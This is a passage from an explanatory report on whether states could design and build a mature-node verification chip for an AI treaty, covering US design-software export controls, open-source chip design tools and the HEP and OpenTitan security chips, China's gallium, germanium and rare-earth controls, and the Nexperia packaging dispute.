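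If Trivium China is right, a team designing a treaty chip could lose access to its design software over a dispute about magnets, even if the chip was entirely acceptable to Washington and the treaty was working well.

### The standing controls

The permanent US controls on design software are much narrower than the letters were. The first came in August 2022, when the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Certain 2021 Wassenaar Arrangement Decisions on Four Section 1758 Technologies* (2022) added software "specially designed" for chips with gate-all-around transistors, which the bureau calls key to nodes of 3 nanometres and below. The control covers this software only if it also turns a circuit description into a finished layout or optimises power or timing.

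The phrase "specially designed" is hard to apply because one program can serve many kinds of chip. The bureau acknowledged this and asked companies which features were particularly suited to gate-all-around circuits. Synopsys, Cadence and Siemens asked how the phrase applied to software that engineers also use for other transistors, according to Export Compliance Daily's *Semiconductor Companies Seek Clarity on New BIS ECAD Software Control* (2022). A very broad definition could have cut designers of mature chips off from general-purpose tools. That evidently did not happen, since the vendors still had a large business in China when the 2025 letters interrupted it.

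The December 2024 rule in the Federal Register added a licence requirement for exporters who know that their design software will help design an advanced-node chip for production in China or another country under a US arms embargo. The same program can therefore need a licence for one Chinese customer but not for another. ArentFox Schiff's *Summary of BIS's December 5, 2024, Chip Controls* also lists a new entry for software used to design advanced packaging.

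| Measure | What triggers it | Effect on the example chip |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 control-list entry | Software specially designed for gate-all-around transistors | None |
| 2024 end-use rule | Known use for an advanced-node chip to be made in China | None |
| 2024 packaging entry | Software for advanced packaging | None with an ordinary package |
| Entity List | A listed buyer | Licence needed if the design team is listed |
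| 2025 letters, now withdrawn | Any party in China | Licence needed at every node |

No later US measure up to early December 2026 appears to have restored the general ban. The summary of changes in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), the rule of 19 November, does not mention design software. According to Morrison Foerster, one part of the rule leaves factories fewer ways to show that an unapproved designer's advanced logic chip is not a restricted AI chip. That test does not apply to chips at 28 nanometres or above.

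The Entity List is the more likely obstacle, because a state might well assign work on a security chip to an institute that the United States has already listed. An unlisted subsidiary of such an institute can buy the software while the Bureau of Industry and Security keeps the affiliates rule suspended.

### The design flow

Designers first simulate the circuit description to check that it behaves correctly. Verilator is a widely used open-source program for this. The description then goes through five more steps.

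| Step | What the software does | Open-source tools |
|---|---|---|
| Synthesis | Turns the description into gates from the factory's library | Yosys |
| Placement and routing | Positions the gates, distributes the clock and draws the wires | OpenROAD |
| Timing analysis | Checks that signals arrive neither too late nor too early | OpenSTA, part of OpenROAD |
| Rule checking | Checks the layout against the factory's rules and against the intended circuit | KLayout, Magic |
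| Mask preparation | Fills empty areas and corrects shapes for optical blurring | Partial: KLayout can add fill |

A mature-node chip needs every step, but the work is easier than on an advanced chip. Timing shows why. A signal leaves one storage element at a tick of the clock and has to settle at the next element before the following tick:

clock period ≥ delay of the first element + delay through the logic + settling time

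Slowing the clock from 100 to 25 megahertz lengthens its period from 10 to 40 nanoseconds, which gives signals more time to arrive. A team with mediocre tools can therefore accept a slower chip. But a signal must also not arrive so early that it overwrites the previous value before the next element has captured it. Slowing the clock does not fix this problem, because it does not depend on the clock period. The team still needs a sound timing program and accurate models of the factory's gates.

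In rule checking, one program measures widths and gaps in the layout, and another works out which circuit the layout would produce and compares it with the netlist. The factory or mask shop usually handles mask preparation. Dummy metal fills empty areas so that polishing leaves the wafer flat, and another program makes the optical corrections. No factory seems to regularly use an open-source program for these corrections. A Chinese factory that already makes 28-nanometre chips must have software for them, but the Dutch control on mask software could make that software harder to update or replace.

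Chinese companies supply tools for some of the chip-design flow. Yicai Global's *Chinese Chip Design Software Stocks Jump as Synopsys, Cadence Weigh Impact* cites industry estimates that foreign vendors hold about 70% of China's EDA market. It also reports that shares in Empyrean rose 14.7% in a day, and those in Semitronix 20%, as news of the restrictions spread. Empyrean is best known for analogue design and circuit simulation, and Semitronix for test structures and yield analysis. Chinese suppliers are generally thought to be weaker in synthesis, placement and routing for large digital chips.

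There is little public evidence on how well the Chinese tools perform at each step. Market share is a poor guide, because a company can sell a lot of simulation software without offering a complete digital flow. But a team could lay out the logic of a security chip with open tools and use Empyrean's for the analogue circuits, which open tools handle less well.

### What the HEP project made

The best evidence that open tools can produce a security chip comes from HEP, a publicly funded German project that began in March 2021. Its chip is a hardware security module, a device that stores keys and performs cryptographic operations with them. The researchers manufactured it at IHP, an institute in Frankfurt (Oder) with its own 130-nanometre line. *Evaluating an open-source hardware approach from HDL to GDS*, by Henkes, Reith and colleagues, explains what each tool did.

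The team wrote the design in SpinalHDL, an open hardware description language, and used a RISC-V processor core called VexRiscv. Yosys carried out synthesis, and OpenROAD placed and routed the result. Commercial or proprietary tools were still necessary for three jobs:

- inserting the scan chain, a test circuit that links the chip's storage elements so that a tester can read and set them
- checking the layout, because IHP's design files had no instructions for doing this in KLayout
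- adding the metal fill, which the factory did itself

The proprietary checks found no errors in the layout that the open tools produced. This is a stronger result than a working chip alone, since a chip can work despite a few rule violations.

The first chip has an area of 11.5 square millimetres, of which 256 kilobytes of memory take up 10.2 and the processor with its extensions takes up 1.3. A software bug involving the memory blocks had forced the team to turn off the program that chooses gate sizes, so they designed the chip for a low speed of 25 megahertz and did not try to optimise the layout. At that speed, the 10-million-cycle signature assumed for the Russian MIK32 would take 0.4 seconds, which is still fast enough.

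The second chip added a masked version of the AES cipher. Masking splits secret data into random shares so that the chip's power use does not reveal the key. The team had tested the masking on a programmable chip and planned to repeat the tests on the manufactured one. They also checked the processor mathematically against the RISC-V instruction set and found several bugs in unusual cases. Later work has addressed these bugs.

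OpenROAD's *Driving an open-source based vision for a resilient supply chain* lists three designs sent to the factory in 2023. The first two used IHP's closed design files and produced working chips. The third used the same circuit as the second, but the team moved to a newer OpenROAD flow that supports IHP's open files. Henkes and colleagues estimate that getting working chips takes about a year and a half.

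The module is not yet a verification chip because it has no permanent memory or random-number generator. Without them, it cannot generate its own unpredictable key or keep one when the power goes off. The project found no suitable open-source version of either component.

The scan chain makes testing much faster, but an attacker who can use it may be able to read out the keys. In separate experiments, the researchers located the chain's storage elements with optical probing and extracted their contents even with the test mode restricted or disabled. A treaty chip would be especially exposed if outsiders tested it, as Aarne and Petrie propose. The tests should therefore take place before the chip generates any key, and the design should erase the key whenever someone enters test mode. Optical probing could defeat that precaution, so the enclosure would still have to keep attackers away from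 the silicon.

### Why the factory's files matter as much as the software

A synthesis program is useless to a team without the factory's process design kit. The kit contains the design rules and device models, and it usually comes with the library of ready-made gates that synthesis uses.

Kits also tie designers to particular software, as the HEP team found when it could not run its checks in KLayout. If a Chinese factory had written its 28-nanometre rule checks only for Siemens's checking program, a team that lost access to that program could not confirm that its layout was fit to manufacture, even though a Chinese company owned the rules. The factory could rewrite the checks for another program, but there can be thousands of them at 28 nanometres, and an error in one could ruin a batch of wafers.

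| Node | Process design kits |
|---|---|
| 180 nm | Open kit from GlobalFoundries |
| 130 nm | Open kits from SkyWater in the United States and IHP in Germany |
| 55–65 nm | Normally closed |
| 28 nm | Closed, under confidentiality agreements |

An open Chinese kit at about 55 nanometres would be very useful because it would be close to the 65-nanometre version of the example chip. There is no good public evidence that such a kit has produced a working security chip.

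Each kit describes one factory's process, so a Chinese team cannot use SkyWater's files to manufacture the same layout in Shanghai. A state does not strictly need an open kit, since its own factory can give its designers a closed one. Openness matters more to the other side of the treaty, which can use a public kit to examine the layout down to individual transistors and run the same checks on it.

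The engineer behind Bunnie Studios, a blog on open hardware, considered this choice when he advised a start-up called Cramium on a 22-nanometre security chip. He would have preferred an open kit, but he thought chips made at the nodes that have one, from 90 to 180 nanometres, could not hold enough memory and were too slow for some newer cryptography. A commenter objected that the memory limit applied only to free production runs, which gave each user about 10 square millimetres. A full exposure field is about 83 times larger, and the commenter said a set of 180-nanometre masks cost under $90,000.

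The engineer replied that such a large chip might cost $200 when a 22-nanometre one cost $5, and that almost nobody would pay the difference. This is a good argument for commercial chips but a weak one for a treaty, because the extra $195 is less than 1% of the price of a $30,000 accelerator and would buy governments a chip that their rivals could inspect. The example chip would also be much smaller than a full exposure field. At the HEP chip's density, a megabyte of memory takes up about 41 square millimetres, which fits within the 100 square millimetres assumed for the large 130-nanometre version.

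### Which blocks the example chip can do without

The example chip needs some closed blocks as well as OpenTitan's open logic, but it could do without several of them.

| Block | Open version | Could the example chip do without it? |
|---|---|---|
| Processor core | Several, including VexRiscv and OpenTitan's core | No |
| Encryption hardware | Yes, including masked AES | Possibly, with slower software |
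| Working memory | Usually supplied by the factory | No |
| Flash memory | None suitable for HEP | Yes, with an external flash chip |
| Permanent key storage | Planned for HEP's successor | Only with a battery to preserve the key |
| Random-number source | None suitable for HEP | No |
| Voltage, temperature and clock sensors | Usually closed | Partly, if the enclosure does the sensing |
| USB and other fast interfaces | Analogue parts usually closed | Yes, with a slow serial link |

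Leaving out on-chip flash would simplify manufacturing the most, because putting flash on the same chip as the logic requires special process steps. The example chip could instead keep its firmware in an ordinary external flash chip and copy it into working memory at start-up. A small program fixed in the silicon would first check the firmware's signature. An attacker might still load an old version that has a valid signature and a known flaw. To prevent this, the chip needs a permanent counter that only goes up, which could be a set of fuses that the chip burns one at a time.

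The random-number source is the hardest block to avoid. Engineers can build one from ordinary gates by sampling the small timing variations in a ring of inverters. They then have to show that the output is unpredictable on the manufacturing process used, at every permitted temperature and voltage, and that an attacker can't bias it from outside.

Closed blocks do not necessarily make China dependent on foreign suppliers. Chinese firms have for years made chips for bank and identity cards, which also need permanent memory and random numbers, so China could probably get the blocks domestically for at least some mature processes. But its rival would still have no way to inspect the designs of those blocks.

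The adviser was much more worried about the interconnect in Cramium's chip than about its proprietary USB circuit and analogue-to-digital converter. The interconnect carries data between the processor, memory and cryptographic hardware, and Cramium planned to generate it with a closed product from Arm, the British chip designer. OpenTitan has an open interconnect, so the example chip would not have this weakness.

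### OpenTitan in silicon

Nuvoton's OpenTitan chips show that the design works in commercial products, but they are not for sale on the open market. lowRISC does not name the chips' process node, so it is hard to tell which version of the example chip they most resemble.

A German version is better documented. Fraunhofer IIS's *Transparent, customizable, post-quantum secure, and CRA-compliant* describes a security chip that three Fraunhofer institutes developed from OpenTitan and GlobalFoundries manufactured in Dresden. The chip includes hardware that performs post-quantum cryptographic operations in milliseconds. This cryptography should resist attacks by future quantum computers. The institutes also offer customised variants, made by GlobalFoundries in small quantities, which would suit a treaty.

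The process is 22 nanometres, slightly finer than the mature nodes considered here. US rules do not class it as an advanced node, because it uses flat transistors and is well above the 16/14-nanometre threshold. The chip's physical security is still unproven. Fraunhofer plans to attack the chip with power measurements, deliberate faults and optical methods, and to image its structures with an electron microscope. Publishing the results would help treaty negotiators, who need to know how much of an OpenTitan chip a well-equipped laboratory can check.

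Neither example shows that open tools can handle OpenTitan. Its developers wrote it in SystemVerilog, a hardware language that the HEP team avoided because Yosys and similar programs did not support it reliably at the time. Converters and newer tool versions have reduced this problem, but a team would have to confirm that the converted circuit still matched the original. A simpler design in the style of HEP would be a safer first project.

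### Whether rivals should trust the same software

Aarne and Petrie's paired design works only if a flaw in one bloc's chip is absent from the other's. Using the same company's software for both chips would weaken that assumption. A corrupted synthesis program could add the same hidden circuit to each chip. Both would then give the same wrong answer, and comparing them would not reveal the flaw. The program would have to recognise the design, but that is easy when the design's source code is public.

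No public evidence suggests that Synopsys, Cadence or Siemens has ever done this, and discovery would ruin the company. But a Chinese official would also have to consider what a government could force a company to do. The 2025 letters show that Washington can make all three vendors stop serving China within days. An order to tamper in secret would be very different, and the letters are not evidence of tampering, but they give China good reason not to rely on the vendors' independence.

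Open tools help because anyone can read their code. But inspection can't ensure that the software adds no hidden circuit, as OpenROAD claims it does. The programs are large, reviewers miss things, and users also have to trust the compiler that turns the code into a running program.

Repeating the work gives better protection. If both sides run the same version of the tools on the same inputs, they can compare the layouts, and any difference needs an explanation. Baker and colleagues' warning about unrepeatable results still applies, but OpenROAD's flow reduces the problem by running without human intervention, and the HEP team published its tools as a package so others could reproduce its results. Both sides would also need the factory's kit, which is a strong argument for using an open one.

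A state can also check the design software's output instead of trusting the software. One tool produces the netlist, and an independent tool proves that the netlist has the same logical function as the source code. A hidden circuit would then escape notice only if an attacker had corrupted both tools or found a trick that the second could not detect. A state could design the chip with Synopsys's commercial tools and check the result with open-source ones.

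Even an honest synthesis program can remove the masking that keeps a chip from leaking its key through its power use. Masking adds steps that do not change the answer, so the program may delete them as superfluous. Logical checks miss the deletion because the circuit still computes the same function, so anyone who relies on masking also has to measure the finished chip. According to RISC-V International, which republished the HEP project's announcement, the researchers extended SpinalHDL to prevent such deletions.

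Bunnie Studios suggests further tests for finished chips whose source code is public. A tester can feed random inputs to both the chip and a simulation and compare the results, or speed up the clock until each part fails. Extra circuitry can slow a signal down, so a block that fails at a much lower clock speed than expected is worth examining. Bunnie Studios accepts that these tests cannot rule out a backdoor, but they limit what one could do unnoticed.

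### Designing the example chip during a cut-off

Suppose the US government sends the three vendors new letters while an unlisted Chinese team is designing the example chip for a Chinese factory. No such case has arisen, so the likely effects are inferred from the 2025 episode and HEP.

A team with software already installed could keep using it until its license keys expired, but without fixes for known bugs or the vendor's help in moving to a new process. A team that had not yet bought its software would have to use Chinese and open-source tools from the start. New letters would not cut off the open-source tools, because US controls generally don't cover published software.

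At 130 nanometres, HEP is nearly a direct precedent. The Chinese factory would need to adapt its design kit to the open tools. The team would need a substitute for the commercial program that inserted HEP's scan chain, or it could omit the scan chain and accept slower, less thorough tests. HEP took about a year and a half to produce a working chip, and a Chinese team would need extra time for the random-number source and permanent memory.

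The same approach should work at 65 nanometres, but the evidence is weaker because no comparable security chip seems to have been published at that node. The approach is most doubtful at 28 nanometres, where the design must satisfy more layout rules and its timing varies more with temperature, voltage and small differences between wafers. OpenROAD reports more than 600 designs sent to factories, but that total does not show how many were at 28 nanometres. A sensible team would finish the 28-nanometre version on its already installed commercial software and use open tools mainly to check the result.

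The state needs design software only until the masks are ready, whereas it needs a scanner for as long as it makes chips. If a cut-off came after the masks were ready, the factory could still print millions of chips from them. The state would need the software again if someone found a flaw in the hardware. An archived copy of the open tools, stored with the factory's kit and the source code, would still run because it needs no licence key that could expire.

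## China's controls on gallium and germanium, and the Nexperia dispute

China also restricts exports, and the United States and its allies rely on it for several metals. Its controls on gallium and germanium would hardly hinder a state making the example chip. A silicon logic chip needs no gallium, and a million of the chips would probably take no more than about a hundred grams of germanium. China's rare-earth controls are a bigger concern, though more for companies that build chipmaking tools than for plants that already have them. The greatest exposure is in packaging. When China stopped exports from a Nexperia packaging plant in October 2025, carmakers ran short of simple chips, many of them cut from wafers made in Europe.

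### From licences to a ban, and its suspension

In July 2023, China's commerce ministry and customs administration announced that exporting eight gallium items and six germanium items would require a licence from 1 August. The list covers the two metals and compounds such as gallium arsenide, gallium nitride and germanium dioxide. The requirement applies to every destination, and exporters must submit the contract and proof of who will use the goods and for what. The list includes the materials that a foreign gas company would need to make germane, the gas from which chip plants deposit germanium, but it does not name germane itself.

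China's Ministry of Commerce went much further on 3 December 2024, the day after the United States announced its third round of chip controls. *Ministry of Commerce Notice 2024 No. 46* (2024) banned exports of all dual-use goods, those with both civilian and military uses, to American military users. It also ended exports of gallium, germanium, antimony and superhard materials to the United States "in principle". The ministry threatened legal action against anyone, in any country, who passed such goods on to an American buyer. This resembles the US foreign direct product rule but is narrower, because it covers only goods originally produced in China, not foreign goods made with Chinese technology.

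After the two presidents met in South Korea, the ministry issued *商务部公告2025年第72号* (2025), which suspended the second clause until 27 November 2026. Three days before the suspension was due to end, the ministry extended it to 27 January 2027, according to Xinhua's *China continues suspending part of control measures on dual-use items export* (2026). Global Times' *China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals* (2026) reports that the ban on sales to military users remains in place.

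The table also includes the rare-earth controls, which matter for chipmaking tools.

| Chinese measure | Announced | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Licences for gallium and germanium, all destinations | July 2023 | In force |
| Ban on dual-use goods for US military users | December 2024 | In force |
| Ban on gallium, germanium, antimony and superhard materials for the US | December 2024 | Suspended until 27 January 2027 |
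| Licences for seven rare earths, all destinations | April 2025 | In force |
| Licences for five more rare earths, and controls on foreign goods containing Chinese rare earths | October 2025 | Suspended until 10 January 2027 |

The Chinese notice lifts only the ban, so exporters still have to apply for licences, and the ministry can delay a shipment by not responding. The White House had said that China would go further and issue general licences for American buyers, which would in effect remove the controls dating from 2023.

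China seems to be delaying permits to export gallium to the United States, even though it has suspended its ban on those exports. *The U.S.-China Trade Truce Has Not Solved the Gallium Problem*, a CSIS analysis by Hart and Funaiole, looked at the trade data in May 2026, six months into the suspension. China's exports of unwrought gallium had fallen by 94% in 2025 and had not recovered. AXT, which makes gallium arsenide wafers in China, said it generally got permits for Asia and Europe but had not received one for the United States. Hart and Funaiole suggest that China's commerce ministry may have a backlog, worry about military uses, want to help Chinese makers of gallium chips, or want to keep leverage in negotiations. They find the backlog explanation less convincing the longer the delay lasts.

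### Did the controls work?

China produced nearly all of the world's primary gallium in 2024, 839 of 848 tonnes, according to *Gallium*, a US Geological Survey summary (Schnebele, 2026). Japan and Russia produced the rest. Producers recover primary gallium mostly while turning bauxite into alumina, and the figures exclude metal recycled from factory scrap. China's share of germanium production is smaller, and it is harder to establish because most producers don't publish their output. *Lessons from China's Weaponisation of Critical Minerals* (Kumar and Kotasthane, 2026) cites a figure of about 60%.

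The next table combines Schnebele's figures with those that Tolcin (2026), in *Germanium*, gives for the same agency. The 2025 figures are estimates.

| United States | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gallium metal imports (kg) | 11,400 | 11,400 | 11,000 | 25,000 |
| Gallium arsenide wafer imports (kg, gross) | 424,000 | 163,000 | 152,000 | 110,000 |
| Reported gallium consumption (kg) | 19,700 | 17,800 | 18,700 | 19,000 |
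| Average gallium import price ($/kg) | 432 | 365 | 439 | 580 |
| Germanium metal imports (kg) | 14,000 | 22,000 | 21,000 | 7,000 |
| Germanium dioxide imports (kg of germanium) | 15,000 | 14,000 | 11,000 | 17,000 |
| Germanium metal price in Europe ($/kg) | 1,294 | 1,392 | 1,991 | 4,100 |

Kumar and Kotasthane conclude from such data that China failed. Prices rose sharply, but American manufacturers used slightly more gallium in 2025, under the ban, than in 2024. They bought it from Japan, Germany and Canada and made more of their own wafers. The agency has published no consumption figures for germanium since 2021, but total imports of the metal and its dioxide fell by only a quarter in 2025. Kumar and Kotasthane think American companies had stocked up beforehand.

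Hart and Funaiole are more pessimistic, although both accounts could be right. Germany, Taiwan and most of the other new suppliers produce no primary gallium. They recycle scrap from chip and wafer factories, and nearly all of that metal first came from China. Recycling can replace Chinese exports for a time, but each round loses some material. Kumar and Kotasthane's data end before April 2026, when the price of gallium outside China reached a record $1,850 a kilogram. Figures for consumption by American manufacturers also exclude the gallium in imported components, so they would not show a shortage at a Taiwanese supplier.

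The fall in wafer imports is weak evidence for either view. Imports fell by 62% in 2023, but China did not require licences until August and had been supplying about 5% of the wafers. Lower demand for phones after the pandemic is a more likely cause.

In the long run, China's position is weaker than its 99% share of gallium output suggests. Schnebele estimates that plants outside China, Japan and Russia could make about 100 tonnes of gallium a year, over five times what American manufacturers report using, but that none was running in 2025. They closed because Chinese gallium was cheap. Hart and Funaiole expect the new projects to reach full capacity in mid-2027 at the earliest.

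### Where the metals go

Gallium is useful because two of its compounds, gallium arsenide and gallium nitride, are semiconductors that work better than silicon for some jobs. Gallium arsenide emits light, which silicon does very poorly, and amplifies radio signals well. Gallium nitride switches high voltages quickly with little loss. Integrated circuits made of these compounds account for 73% of American gallium consumption, and optical parts such as lasers, LEDs and solar cells account for 26%.

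None of the three versions of the example chip needs gallium. An ordinary logic chip has silicon transistors that contain small amounts of boron, phosphorus or arsenic, and wiring made of metals such as copper, aluminium and tungsten. Laboratories that inspect chips do need some gallium, because many of their cutting instruments use a beam of gallium ions, but each instrument's source holds less than a gram.

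Most germanium goes into optics. Fibre makers add germanium dioxide to the glass core to raise its refractive index, which keeps the light inside, and infrared cameras have germanium lenses. Chipmakers use much less. Some grow silicon-germanium crystal on either side of the gate in p-type transistors, which carry current as positive charges. Germanium atoms are larger than silicon atoms, so the crystal squeezes the channel under the gate and the charges move through it faster.

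A 130-nanometre logic process doesn't need germanium. The IHP line that made the HEP security chip offers silicon-germanium transistors for radio circuits, but a designer can leave them out. At 65 nanometres, silicon-germanium layers appeared mainly in fast processors, and at 28 nanometres only some factories use them. The example chip can run slowly, so its designers could choose a process without germanium at any of the three nodes.

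### How much germanium a million chips would take

Suppose that the 28-nanometre version does have silicon-germanium layers. If they are 30 nanometres thick, cover a tenth of a 300-millimetre wafer and have germanium in a quarter of the atomic positions, the amount follows from three steps:

- The wafer's area is 707 square centimetres, so the layers cover 70.7.
- At a thickness of 30 nanometres, or 0.000003 centimetres, their volume is about 0.00021 cubic centimetres.
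- A cubic centimetre of this crystal contains about 1.46 grams of germanium, so each wafer holds about 0.31 milligrams.

A plant has to buy more germanium than its chips contain, because most of the germane gas passes through the chamber without reacting, and some of the rest coats the walls or goes onto test wafers. The last column of the table assumes that only 1% of the germanium ends up in the chips.

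| Chip size | Wafers for a million chips | Germanium in the layers | Germanium bought |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 mm² | 170 | 0.05 g | 5 g |
| 100 mm², 80% yield | 2,000 | 0.6 g | 62 g |
| 100 mm², about half survive | 3,200 | 1.0 g | 99 g |

The 99 grams of germanium needed in the worst case would cost about $530 at the October 2025 European price of $5,380 a kilogram. Purified germane costs much more than the metal it contains, but far less than a set of masks. The United States imported 24 tonnes of germanium in 2025, or about 99 grams every two minutes. Even if only a thousandth of the germanium reached the wafer, making the chips would take about a kilogram, which one American recycler could supply.

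Tungsten is more important for this chip. Plants use it to fill the small vertical contacts that join the transistors to the first layer of wiring and, on older chips with aluminium wiring, to connect the upper layers. *Do China's export curbs on tungsten threaten Japan's AI chip supply chain?* (Ma, 2026) describes it as widely used in chipmaking. A film 300 nanometres thick over a whole wafer weighs about 0.4 grams, over a thousand times as much as the germanium, though polishing then removes most of it. With six such films per wafer, 3,200 wafers would need about 8 kilograms, not counting waste in deposition. That is still a small order, but tungsten is much harder to design out.

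### Optical links and power parts

The equipment around a verification chip is more exposed to these controls than the chip itself. Data centres connect accelerators with optical links. The lasers in these links are made of gallium arsenide or indium phosphide, and the indium phosphide lasers often have some gallium in the layers that emit light. The receivers often use germanium detectors, and the fibre has germanium in its core. Hart and Funaiole point out that power supplies for data centres increasingly use gallium nitride. Tom's Hardware's *China strategically slows exports of critical materials used in semiconductor fabrication* reports slower shipments of germanium and quartz to Taiwan, where many of the world's electronics suppliers are, and calls the slowdown a threat to the optical supply chain.

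Higher prices alone would not stop production of these parts. A gallium nitride transistor with an area of 10 square millimetres and a layer 5 micrometres thick contains about 0.26 milligrams of gallium, which costs a twentieth of a cent at the record price. The danger is that a component maker can't get the material at all and has to stop production until it can.

The minimal verification chip needs hardly any of these parts. It can send its signed readings to the host computer over a slow electrical connection, and it uses so little power that an ordinary silicon regulator is enough. Only Petrie and Aarne's strongest design would need fast optical links, and a small chip made on an old process is too slow for that design.

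A severe shortage would affect the accelerators first. It would delay the data centres but not the verification chip, and the treaty parties would have less AI hardware to verify.

### Rare earths and the makers of chip tools

The machines on a production line use rare earths. The motors that move wafers contain strong magnets, some of which need dysprosium or terbium. Etchers need yttrium because the plasma that cuts the wafer also erodes the inside of the chamber, and particles from the walls can ruin chips if they land on a wafer. Toolmakers coat the exposed parts with yttrium oxide, which resists the plasma.

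China has required licences for yttrium, dysprosium, terbium and four other rare earths since April 2025. The trade truce left this requirement in place, according to Global Rift's *China's Rare-Earth Truce Now Expires January 10* (2026). The truce covers only the controls of October 2025, which the Ministry of Commerce suspended in *商务部、海关总署公告2025年第70号* (2025). The ministry later extended the suspension to 10 January 2027 (AsiaOne, *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January*, 2026). Jones Day (2025) describes the original suspension as made in exchange for a pause in the US affiliates rule. The US pause now ends around the same date.

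If the October controls return, a Dutch or Japanese toolmaker could need a Chinese licence to export a machine that contains Chinese rare earths. Jones Day writes that one of the suspended notices also extends restrictions to affiliates of companies China has listed. Toolmakers would have to trace materials through several layers of suppliers, much as they must trace American parts under American rules.

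The existing licences have already caused a serious shortage of yttrium. *比中国贵125倍！欧洲日本百万美元难买氧化钇* (王, 2026), an article on the Chinese news site Guancha, quotes prices from the British agency Argus. In November 2026, yttrium oxide cost about $1.15 million a tonne in Europe and $9,144 in China. China exported 18 tonnes to Japan in the first nine months of 2026, compared with 887 a year earlier. Japan found some elsewhere, but its total imports still fell by about 70%. Two North American coating companies had to pause part of their production.

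Chip plants do not seem to have been affected yet. The Japanese memory maker Kioxia says its production is unaffected, and 王 thinks large customers probably had stocks. New supply is coming slowly. A Colorado plant delivered its first yttrium oxide to a customer in November 2026, but the Australian company Lynas does not plan to produce yttrium in Malaysia until 2028, and a French project expects its raw material from Brazil the same year.

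Stocks can last because, on a rough estimate, each etcher needs little coating material. If an etcher has half a square metre of surface coated 0.15 millimetres thick, the coating weighs about 375 grams. Spraying wastes a lot, so the coating company might use 2 kilograms. At the European price, that is $2,300 of material for a machine that costs millions of dollars. Toolmakers could easily pay this, and a government could reserve a few hundred kilograms for them. The example chip needs even less, since a run of 3,200 wafers might wear out one set of coated parts in each etcher, or none. Older etchers often had anodised aluminium or aluminium oxide inside, which shed more particles but still produced 130-nanometre chips.

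The controls have also disrupted a supply line to China's own chip industry. The Japanese company Mitsui Kinzoku planned to buy yttrium in China, turn it into coating material in Fukuoka and sell it to Chinese toolmakers. It opened a sales office in Shenyang in April, but by August its president said yttrium was too scarce for the company to export any coating material to China.

### The Nexperia dispute

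Nexperia makes diodes, transistors and simple logic chips, which often cost a few cents each and are in almost every car. The company is Dutch, but the Chinese electronics group Wingtech has owned it since 2019. Nexperia makes many of its wafers in Hamburg and Manchester. According to the head of its Chinese business, about 70% of its shipments before the dispute came from a packaging plant in Dongguan in southern China (Yicai Global, *Chipmaker Nexperia Has Rebuilt Supply Chain in China Despite Control Dispute*).

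On 30 September 2025, the Dutch economy minister used a 1952 law to gain the power to block or reverse Nexperia's decisions. The government said it feared that Zhang Xuezheng, Nexperia's chief executive and Wingtech's founder, was moving technology and production out of Europe. An Amsterdam court suspended Zhang in early October. Nexperia also faced US export restrictions, because Wingtech was on the Entity List and the affiliates rule had just extended that listing to subsidiaries such as Nexperia.

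China responded on 4 October by barring Nexperia's Chinese business and its subcontractors from exporting finished chips. Carmakers began to run short within weeks. Honda stopped a factory in Mexico, and Volkswagen warned that it might have to halt production. Other companies make similar diodes, but they could not replace Nexperia's output immediately, and carmakers have to test new parts before relying on them. Later in October, Nexperia's Dutch management stopped sending wafers to Dongguan, saying that the Chinese business had not paid for them.

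The worst of the shortage passed after China began to allow exports for civilian use in November. The Dutch minister suspended the order on 19 November, but the court's measures stayed in place and Nexperia's Dutch and Chinese sides did not reunite. The Chinese business started looking for other wafers in the last quarter of 2025, and Yicai Global reported in September 2026 that it had gradually rebuilt its supply chain. Yicai's source was a manager at the Chinese business, who has an interest in sounding confident, but Nexperia's Dutch side has made much the same point in a lawsuit.

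Nexperia is seeking $2 billion from Wingtech and three others, alleging that they set up a competing supply chain in China (Li, *Nexperia takes Wingtech to court over alleged rival chip supply chain*, 2026). Wingtech rejects the claim and says the court-appointed managers discriminate against Chinese investors (Global Times, *Wingtech rejects allegations in Nexperia's $2 billion lawsuit*, 2026). A Dutch court has granted an injunction that protects Nexperia's intellectual property in the EU (Evertiq, *Nexperia sues Wingtech for $2 billion in damages*, 2026).

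On 11 November 2026, the Amsterdam court placed further limits on Wingtech, including an order to withdraw certain claims from Chinese courts. It capped the penalties for disobeying at €300 million. Global Times' *Wingtech to appeal Dutch court's provisional ruling on Nexperia dispute* (2026) reports that Wingtech plans to appeal and says the ruling has no effect in China. The court-appointed officials will now find out whether investors want a stake in Nexperia. Wingtech claims that the officials proposed separating the Chinese operations, but they deny planning a split (Evertiq's *Nexperia officials to sound out investors* (2026)).

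### Packaging a verification chip

A state could control its chip's design, masks and fabrication plant and still be unable to use the chips, because the last manufacturing step happens in a rival's territory. A mature node does not protect against this, since the Nexperia chips were much simpler than a verification chip and were made on very old processes. Applying the Nexperia case to a treaty chip is an inference, as nobody has tried to make one this way.

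The Nexperia dispute is evidence against relying on mutual dependence to keep such a supply chain open, even though the side with the wafers and the side with the packaging plant both lose if either stops. China closed the export route within days of the Dutch order, and the Dutch management cut off the wafers the same month, although both must have known how much they depended on each other. That dependence may have helped bring about the partial settlement in November. A treaty inspectorate waiting for verification chips could probably have waited those few weeks, but not the year or more that the company has remained divided.

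Foreign packaging is also a security risk. The packaging company handles the bare chip, so it could substitute another one or put a second chip in the same package. X-rays of a sample would probably catch a crude addition, but not a well-made substitute. The owner can reduce the risk by having each chip generate its secret key only after it returns from packaging, so the packaging company never handles a chip containing a key. This doesn't help if the company has substituted the chip.

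Packaging the chips domestically is much simpler. A small security chip can use an old method in which a machine connects the chip to its package with fine metal wires. If each chip has 100 wires and a machine attaches ten a second, a million chips take about 116 days on one machine, or 12 days on ten. The method is the same for all three versions. China has a large packaging industry. The United States sends most of its commercial chips to Asia for packaging, but it has plants that package chips for military customers, and one of them could probably package these.

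The verification chip's circuit board will also need cheap parts, including the kinds of diodes and transistors that Nexperia makes. If each device uses 20 of them at 5 cents apiece, the parts for a million devices would cost $1 million. A state could buy them all in advance, from more than one supplier, for much less than a single lithography scanner costs.

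## Permissions for sharing the design and supplying the tools

A state with a working plant, its own design software and its own packaging may still need export licences, both for its engineers to discuss the chip with the rival's engineers and for its plant to obtain tools and parts. US law allows a lot of joint design if the parties intend to publish the result, but it is stricter about supplying a plant. Its exceptions for arms-control treaties cover inspectors' equipment, and officials can easily withdraw the permissions they give to whole plants in China.

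No government has applied these rules to a verification chip, so their effects on one are inferred here from the legal texts.

### When a conversation is an export

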